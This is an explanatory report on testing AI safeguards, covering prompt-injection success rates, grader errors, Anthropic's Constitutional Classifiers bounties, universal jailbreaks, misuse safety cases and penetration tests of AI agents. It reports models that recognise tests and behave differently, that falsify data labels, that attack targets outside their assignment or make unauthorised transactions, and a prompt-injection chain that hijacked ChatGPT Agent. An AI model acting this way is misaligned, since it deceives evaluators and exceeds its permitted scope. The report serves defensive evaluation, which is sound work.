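| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% (15) | |

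All the figures except those for Opus 4.6 come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to assess their security. The first row is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 results are from the Opus 5 system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Astra figure is from OpenAI's system card.

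The success rate over repeated attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate. If attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, a 4.7% chance per attempt would become 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because successes cluster on the weaker targets. To measure the risk from persistent attackers, testers therefore have to make all the attempts.

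The number of attempts also affects how useful a safeguard looks. Suppose a safeguard cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 3%, a reduction of 70%. Over 50 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 99% to 78%.

The success of attacks also depends on the environment in which the agent works. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed, even without extra safeguards. It also reports that safeguards for Opus 4.8 reduced the success rate of single attempts in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, but that the browser results were much worse. Opus 5 seems to have improved a lot in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, this result is still compatible with successful attacks in about 2% of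 similar scenarios.

Comparisons between developers' cards need care even when the number of attempts is the same. GPT-5.6 Sol has a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, because the two used different sets of Gray Swan's attacks. Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra, but the difference between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% isn't a fair measure of the gap. In OpenAI's internal test, which used different attacks again, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

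The shop should test with as many emails as an attacker can actually send. Its claim allowed ten per campaign, so it should measure how often attackers succeed within ten emails. If the shop locks an account after three flagged emails, it should keep the lock on during the test and let the attacker open new accounts.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on a grader, human or automated, to decide which answers were harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader misses a fifth of them. It counts 80, so the measured rate is 8% instead of 10%. If a safeguard then cuts the true number to 10 and the grader still misses a fifth, it counts 8. Both measured rates are too low, but they still show the correct tenfold reduction.

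Suppose the grader also flags 2% of harmless answers. Without the safeguard, it flags 80 harmful answers and 18 harmless ones, giving a rate of 9.8%. This is close to the true 10% only because the false flags nearly cancel out the harmful answers it misses. With the safeguard, it flags 8 harmful answers and about 20 harmless ones, giving a rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 1%. The tenfold improvement therefore looks like a 3.5-fold one. As safeguards improve and harmful answers become rarer, false flags make up more of the measured rate.

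Testers can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In the example, the corrected share of harmful answers is (2.8% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 1%. To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of answers by hand, including some that the grader did not flag. These estimates are also uncertain. If the grader flags 80 of 100 hand-graded harmful answers, the 95% interval for s is about 71% to 87%.

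The correction also assumes that s and f are the same with and without the safeguard, which may be false. If the filter and the grader are similar models, the harmful answers that get past the filter are likely to be ones the grader also misses. The grader's miss rate would then be higher with the filter on, and the filter would look more effective than it is.

Nasr and colleagues found model graders so unreliable that they checked every successful attack by hand. Automated attackers that optimise for a grader's score can learn to fool the grader instead of breaking the defence. Eslamimehr lists other known biases of LLM judges, which can prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers from their own model family. In his comparison of ten models, he hid the models' names and used judges from other families. But only 375 of the 794 responses received a usable grade, and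 no human checked the grades. Missing grades can also distort a result, for example if judges fail more often on the worst answers.

OpenAI's card illustrates how graders behave on very rare events. The company's monitor rates bad behavior by agents from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action was part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes. Every 4 it has given was a false alarm, except in artificial cases written to test the monitor.

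### Models that notice the test

A correctly graded test can still mislead if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported evidence in 2025 that models hide their actions less often when they think they are being tested.

Apollo also tested Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

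Those percentages cover only what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls that text better than Sol does, so some awareness may go unmentioned.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

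One way to make tests realistic is to build them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had the models Sol and Astra each generate a new one, with an LLM simulating the tools. Another model then tried to tell the simulated runs from the originals. It mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

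Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. With so few flags, a rough 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%. Milder flags were also less common for Astra, but it received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and similar credentials.

The simulation did not remove awareness. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference, but the check can't detect awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

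The shop could do something similar with last month's email by inserting attacks into real conversations and replaying them in a copy of the system that can't move money. The harmless cases would then be real, which should make the false positive rate more trustworthy.

### The same model under different rules

Even a realistic test shows how a model behaves under only one set of instructions. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) studied what happens when only the rules change. In its game, three copies of a model each hold some resources and must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short in a round, one of five rules decides who is eliminated: the poorest copy, the richest, one drawn at random, one chosen by vote, or no one until the last round. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

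Changing only the rule moved the average share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Removing the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents eliminated on average, and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58%.

In one-round games with GPT-5.1 under the rule that removes the poorest, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions included a sentence saying that the poorest was at risk. When Chen deleted that sentence and left the payoffs unchanged, the rate fell to 22%. Over three rounds without the sentence, it rose to 65%, because the agents worked out the rule from who had disappeared.

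The agents in the game can't talk to each other, and elimination is the only kind of loss, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a refund agent would behave. Chen argues that other deployers should reuse the procedure rather than the numbers, and repeat it whenever the model, the prompt, the resources or the rules change.

More realistic tests have given similar results. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but Astra's only from 6.8% to 4.3%. A deployer who tested the policy only on Sol would therefore greatly overestimate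 its benefit for Astra.

A vendor's test result may not apply to a shop that uses the same model, because the two may give their agents different instructions. For example, the vendor may have told its agent to pass every doubtful case to a person, while the shop tells its agent to settle claims under $50 quickly. If the shop can't repeat the whole test, it can run 100 randomly chosen cases from it under its own rules. Suppose the vendor reported a 2% miss rate. If the shop finds nine misses, the vendor's figure almost certainly doesn't apply to its agent. Three misses would be consistent with 2%, but also with a rate as high as 8%, so the shop would need to test more cases before relying on the vendor's figure.

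## Expert red teaming and safety cases

A success rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how much time, skill and money a determined attacker would need to defeat a safeguard. Suppose the shop pays an expert to break its filter, and she needs nine days to get her first wrongful refund.

Whether she can reuse her method matters just as much. Few fraudsters would bother if they had to start again and spend nine days on each refund. But if the same method works on every later order, she has found a universal jailbreak, and a fraudster would need to spend the nine days only once.

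The effort needed to break a safeguard is harder to interpret than a success rate. A safeguard that takes an expert nine days to break might take a beginner three months, or ten minutes if the expert has posted her method online. Companies can put a price on this effort with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. An unclaimed reward of $20,000 is some evidence that a safeguard is hard to break, but it might also mean that the people who could break it had better-paid work.

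### Five principles for testing safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models and published five principles for such tests in February 2025. They also form a sequence of steps. According to UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy forbids users to do something, while a requirement says that the safeguards must prevent them from being able to do it. It should also name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions.
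2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behavior out of the system, some keep certain people out of it altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Document the evidence that they are sufficient. This can come from red teaming (of the whole set or of single parts), tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
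4. Plan regular reassessment, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The developer should show this justification to outsiders for criticism and ideally publish a version without the sensitive details.

For the shop, the first step corresponds roughly to its claim about 200 attack campaigns, and the fourth to a rule to repeat the test whenever the model changes. The last step is the hardest. If a red team fails to break the safeguards in 500 hours, that is evidence that they work, but none of the five steps specifies how many hours are enough.

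### One safeguard, three tests

Anthropic tested versions of its Constitutional Classifiers safeguard in three ways, and the results seem at first to disagree. The safeguard is a pair of filters around a Claude model, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the constitution), have a language model generate examples of each, and train the filters on those examples. The output filter scores an answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off partway.

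The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would extract detailed information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a beginner would need reliable answers to nearly all the questions that come up in a complex technical process, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help much less.

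The first test was a closed bug bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if an LLM grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

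None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that standard, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best participant answered only six questions across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product.

The researchers then built improved filters, this time only for chemical weapons, and tested them automatically with 5,681 attack prompts based on techniques that weren't in the training data. (The company's blog post gives the number as 10,000.) The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable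 for questions about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody succeeded with all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four received $55,000 in total.

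The bounty and the public challenge took similar total effort, and the most obvious reason their outcomes differed is that the safeguard had probably changed. A filter that blocks 44% of all traffic is hard to get past. Participants in the public challenge also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while participants in the bounty got only one round of feedback and one retry for most of the program. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were detailed enough.

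Chance could explain the difference too. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours, and the public challenge produced one in 3,700. The rule is only a rough guide here, since an hour of one person's work isn't equivalent to an hour of another's. The 4,720 hours also come to only about 26 per active participant, and the public challenge's total to about 11, so the 4,720-hour total doesn't mean that one person could work on the problem full-time for two years and fail.

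In the automated test, a success rate of 4.4% means that about 250 prompts got through, but no single technique among them got answers to all ten questions. The rate does not indicate how long a person would need to find a technique that does.

The bounty also turned up problems outside the filters. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that let up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, reach the user after the output filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, since those were what they were studying, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

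The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer with a simple model of a process with many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, he gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. This is a decent reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the main danger, but it assumes that he can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another model. Willison's point is stronger for harms that need only one good answer.

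### What replaced the first version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the original design and three newer ones in similar bounties, with eight questions each. They counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail score of an unprotected model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

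| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
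| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

So more testing did produce four universal jailbreaks of the original design. The people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only universal jailbreak of the second design took 100 hours, almost four times as long as the average participant in the 2025 bounty spent.

The production version saves money by starting with a probe, a simple calculation that costs almost nothing because it uses values the protected model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system then combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe's scores are less correlated with the filter's than two separate filters' scores are with each other. This agrees with Yang's finding that a second safeguard of a different kind adds more than another model of the same kind.

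The savings are large, and the refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and made one high-risk finding, the lowest rate of the four designs. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The designs also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments during testing. The new version is probably harder to break than the original, but one finding is too few to establish by how much.

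### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's experts record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the second took about 40 times as much expert time as the first. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies gave figures of ten minutes and seven hours, probably for the same pair.

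That is a big improvement in half a year, but seven hours is still only one working day for one expert, and the result covers one pair of models and one kind of request. Davies reports that, in one comparison, jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which suggests that models don't become hard to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. Developers have to invest in safeguards, and they seem to have focused on the areas they fear most.

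UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its published times for finding them cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They also may not reflect what attackers now need. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, finding another jailbreak depends less on expert hours and more on computing power and on how many attempts the developer allows before closing an account.

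This kind of red teaming also helps developers repair their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of its safeguards and that their findings helped the company strengthen them. NIST (2025) confirmed that the joint work had led to security improvements at both companies. The institutes have to test again after each repair to see how much it helped.

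### From effort to risk

A developer that knows its safeguards withstand an expert for seven hours still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use red-team effort to estimate harm and compare that estimate with a limit set in advance.

Clymer and colleagues present their argument as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a British defence standard's definition, which requires the argument to be valid, comprehensible and applicable to a given environment. For a weak model, the argument can be that it isn't capable of the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that is capable of it, so their argument depends on the safeguards.

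The safety case's main claim is that the AI assistant adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm. Three claims support it. First, the model could add serious risk only by helping beginners along one particular route to large-scale harm. Second, the risk on that route stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its own procedures. Third, the safeguards will remain in place. Nearly all of the argument supports the second claim.

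To support the safety case, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. Each red teamer tries to get as many of them answered as possible, in any order, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. Closing testers' accounts would make these curves erratic, so the developer tells a tester when she would have lost her account, lets her continue, and adds the time she would have needed to get a new one. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

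The curves then go into a model of attackers' behavior. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from one success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying before they give up, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift. (Their formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

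Threat experts estimate p(t) without the assistant and, with the help of capability tests, p(t) with an unprotected one. The red team's results are needed only to get from the unprotected assistant to the safeguarded one:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per week if nothing stopped him, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. An attacker with r answers has the same chance of success as he would without safeguards, but he gets them E(r) later, and many attackers will have given up by then.

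The developer doesn't release the assistant if the estimated harm is above T. After the release, red teamers keep searching, with the same access to the internet and black markets as real attackers. If they find something that would push the estimate above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation in which every safeguard suddenly fails. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could carry out in a few days, and they leave that case unsolved.

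### The calculation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A kind of fraud takes weeks to prepare, and each success does $1 million of damage. Every year 100 people attempt it. Fifty give up after four weeks, 40 after ten weeks and ten after 30 weeks. The developer's threshold is $500,000 of added damage per year.

With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is zero for the first two weeks of work and then rises by one percentage point per week. Without any assistant, it is a fifth of that. The three groups' chances are 2%, 8% and 28% with the unprotected assistant, and 0.4%, 1.6% and 5.6% without it. On average, there are 7 successes a year with the assistant and 1.4 without it, so an unprotected assistant adds $5.6 million of damage.

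The red team finds that getting each request past the safeguards takes an attacker two extra days. He needs one answer per working day, so he now works at a third of his former speed. After 30 weeks, he has made ten weeks' progress and has an 8% chance of success. The people who give up after four or ten weeks would do better without the assistant, so they don't use it. (The published formula doesn't allow for this choice and can give a safeguarded assistant a negative uplift.) The yearly total is 1.64 successes, so the assistant adds $240,000 of damage, about half the threshold. All of the added damage comes from the ten most persistent people.

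The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| As above | $0.24 million |
| 200 attempts instead of 100 | $0.48 million |
| 20 people last 30 weeks, and 40 stop after four | $0.48 million |
| Evasion takes one day per request instead of two | $1.3 million |
| The unprotected assistant raises the chance by two points a week | $1.5 million |
| A universal jailbreak takes each attacker two weeks to find and then always works | $3.8 million |
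| Someone posts a universal jailbreak online | $5.6 million |

The estimated damage depends most on whether attackers must spend time evading the safeguards once or every time. If each attacker has to spend two weeks only once, the safeguards remove just a third of the damage, even though two weeks is a lot of work for a single jailbreak. If each attacker needed only seven hours, as AISI's experts did, the assistant would add about $5.4 million in damage, almost as much as with no safeguards. Beginners would usually need longer than AISI's experts, but they could also copy someone else's method.

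The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore has safeguards that make attackers pay again. It closes the accounts of people who keep making suspicious requests, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price drops to what a beginner, defined as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, might pay. In Anthropic's public challenge, a $20,000 prize was enough to get a universal jailbreak within days. The winners reported it to Anthropic, and a criminal would probably have to pay more, but the prize gives some idea of the price.

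### How far to trust the argument

A failed attack doesn't show whether a safeguard is strong enough, so a safety case has to state how much effort is enough and why. The developer then has to defend many numbers that no red team has measured. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgment to show that the test requests are representative and to support the model's assumptions and most of its inputs. In the invented example, raising the help an unprotected assistant gives from one point a week to two increased the added damage sixfold, and red teaming could not have shown which figure was right.

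Safety cases in older industries have firmer foundations. Engineers can often measure how quickly a valve wears out, whereas people attacking an AI safeguard look for new ways to make it fail. The definition in the defence standard also assumes a given environment, but an AI assistant's environment changes as soon as somebody posts a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that if developers make every estimate as cautious as possible, alarms will go off so often that they burden companies unnecessarily.

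Their defence is convincing if the aim is to find out which assumptions matter, but less so if a developer wants to claim that the risk is below the threshold T, because plausible changes to the inputs can move the result from half of T to 11 times T. Britain's nuclear industry capped the reliability that anyone could assume for software, but Clymer and colleagues' case has no such cap for safeguards. If a regulator allowed developers to assume at most a tenfold reduction from safeguards, the added damage in the invented example would be $560,000 instead of $240,000, and the developer couldn't release the assistant.

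A failed search may also mean that the searchers were weak. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, 569,000 bounty attempts produced no universal jailbreak of the two-stage filter, but experts outside the bounty then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. To reduce this risk, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case hires testers with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers may not own shares in the company, because shareholders would profit from a smooth release. However, the case requires only that testers be better on average than individual beginners, and that comparison doesn't cover a beginner who downloads an expert's jailbreak.

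When testers fail to break a safeguard, their results on other systems can help show whether they had the skill to find a flaw. Bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in the original Constitutional Classifiers design, so when similar bounties found none in later versions, lack of skill probably wasn't the reason. A developer can test its red team's skill directly by including a weakened copy of the safeguard among the real ones, without saying which is which. If the team can't break the weakened copy either, its failure to break the real safeguard is little evidence that the safeguard works.

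## Penetration tests and their reports

The expert who spent nine days on the shop's filter attacked only one safeguard. A thief might instead log in through a forgotten staff account, or break into a server that nobody has updated for a year, without having to fool the language model. A penetration test looks for such routes, and the shop can show the resulting report to its bank.

### Four phases

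NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the organization being tested set goals and rules, and management approves them in writing. The rules may limit the testers to certain systems, tools or hours of the day.

During discovery, the testers find out which machines and programs are running and check them against databases of known weaknesses. An automatic scanner stops there, listing weaknesses that may exist. In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit these weaknesses, and a successful attack proves that the weakness is real. A successful attack often gives only limited access, but the testers can use that access to explore further and attack again. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness.

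The testers keep logs and send interim reports throughout the test, and at the end they describe each weakness, rate its risk and recommend a fix.

The result also depends on what the testers and staff know beforehand. Testers playing outsiders start with little more than a list of network addresses, while those playing insiders get, for example, an ordinary employee's access. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a summary of the NIST guide, also distinguishes overt tests, which the IT staff know about, from covert ones, which only senior management knows about. Overt tests are cheaper and less risky. A covert test would show the shop whether anyone reacts to its alert system when staff aren't expecting a test.

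### What an AI agent adds to the scope

An agent gives attackers something new to aim at. As OpenAI explains in a post about its Atlas browser, an attacker can target the agent working inside the browser instead of looking for a flaw in the browser's own code. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing four layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure underneath, and any messages between agents. For the refund agent, the scope should include:

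- **Tools and permissions.** Testers check what each tool can do and whether the agent has more access than its job requires.
- **Retrieved documents.** If the agent looks things up in help articles and old support tickets, testers check who can add to them and which ones each customer's session can reach. OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure if the search returns a document that the customer may not see, even if the model then declines to use it.
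- **Stored credentials.** These are the passwords and keys with which the agent logs in to the email, order and payment systems.
- **Model weights.** The learned numbers that make up the model are on the developer's servers, so the shop needs the developer's own evidence that they are safe. A company that runs its own copy has to test the servers that hold it.
- **Third-party connectors.** The agent may use another company's software to track parcels. The shop can't authorise an attack on that company's servers, so a test often leaves them out even though customers' data passes through them.

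OWASP AI Exchange also calls for testers to check that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs, since doing so could destroy the evidence an investigator would need.

### One finding, from discovery to retest

Suppose the shop hires two testers from 9 to 20 March. They test a copy of version 4.2 filled with invented customers, and the shop gives them one customer's account and a description of the agent's tools.

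On the second day, the testers find that the order-lookup tool logs in with a credential that can read every customer's orders. No customer can use the tool directly, so a tester who looked only at the software might rate this a minor flaw. The testers then send the agent 40 emails with hidden instructions, and six of its replies (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%) contain another customer's home address. The outgoing filter was set to detect card numbers and missed the addresses.

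A useful entry in a penetration test report gives the date, the version tested, the steps to reproduce the problem, the number of attempts and the transcripts of the successful ones. Readers can't tell from an entry that says only "the agent may disclose personal data" whether the testers saw this happen or only thought it possible.

The testers rate the finding as high severity. Many reports score flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but SANS, a security training organisation, quotes an expert's warning that the score is "only one part of the risk story". SANS also mentions tools that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, or list the flaws they already exploit. Those tools cover published flaws in widely used software, so they can't help with a credential that the shop set up itself. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange would also consider how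 much the agent does without a person, whether the effect lasts into later sessions or can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it, which nobody can once an address has been disclosed.

The shop first adds a line to the model's instructions telling it never to reveal another customer's details. In a retest on 25 March, all 40 emails fail. The testers keep the finding open because 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 7% and the credential can still read every order. The shop then replaces the credential with one that works only for the customer whose email the agent is answering. On 2 April, the testers send requests for other customers' orders straight to the lookup tool, which rejects them all. They close the finding after checking that a customer's own orders still come back.

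The bank may see only the summary page:

| On the summary page | In the body of the report |
|---|---|
| High-severity findings: 1 found, 1 fixed | The retest covered this finding only, on version 4.2 |
| Payment system: no findings | The testers had no permission to attack the payment software |
| Prompt injection: resolved | The testers used the text of emails but no attachments |
| Overall risk: low | A manager accepted two medium findings without fixing them |

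Every line of the summary is true, but it lists "no findings" for the payment system only because nobody tested it. The bank should ask for lists of the test's exclusions and the unfixed findings.

It should also compare the dates with the shop's later changes. A switch to a new model in April would make the email results out of date, but the lookup tool's limit should still hold, because it doesn't depend on the model.

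Radack recommends analysing the root cause of findings, which here means asking why the tool had such a powerful credential. The engineer who set it up may have set up the other tools in the same way.

### Two flaws that seemed harmless

In July 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found an attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses the web on a user's behalf. The attack combined software flaws with a weakness of the model. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released product.

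According to OpenAI, the team found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit them, because other security measures stood in the way. On further analysis, it got past those measures by combining the two flaws with agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection takes over an agent. The whole chain worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. (This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.)

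Separate tests of the software and the model could easily have missed this. A software tester might have recorded two flaws that no attacker could use. A model tester would have measured how often hidden instructions fooled the agent, without knowing what an attacker could do next. VentureBeat noted that when OpenAI launched the product, it reported a score of 95% against one class of irrelevant instructions on web pages. That score doesn't contradict CAISI's 50%, because the attacks were different. But a buyer who knew only the 95% would have had little reason to expect a takeover of the session.

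The shop should tell its model testers about every software flaw, including those that seem impossible to exploit. Its software testers should assume that an attacker already controls the model's output, and find out what the attacker could do with that control.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports a similar case from 2026, when researchers at Zenity Labs found a familiar kind of web vulnerability in ChatGPT Workspace Agents. An employee who fell for a single phishing message could have unknowingly launched an agent inside her company that an outside attacker controlled.

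### Ten testers on the same network

Even with a sensible scope, the findings depend heavily on who does the testing. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the same live network of about 8,000 machines, which belonged to a large university's computer science department. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

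Together, the professionals found 49 different valid vulnerabilities. Each found between 3 and 13, so even the two who found the most reported only about a quarter of the total. Eight of the ten found the same way into a Windows machine, and six found a flaw in the same kind of server-management system, but their findings otherwise overlapped very little. They made 69 valid findings in all, which implies that about 40 of the 49 vulnerabilities were each found by only one person.

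All ten testers found at least one critical vulnerability, so any one of their reports would have looked competent. But a client who had hired only one of them would have received a very incomplete list of vulnerabilities, and an eleventh tester would probably have found more.

The researchers also built an AI agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran it for 16 hours but counted only the first ten. These are some of the results:

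| Tester | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, an older research agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

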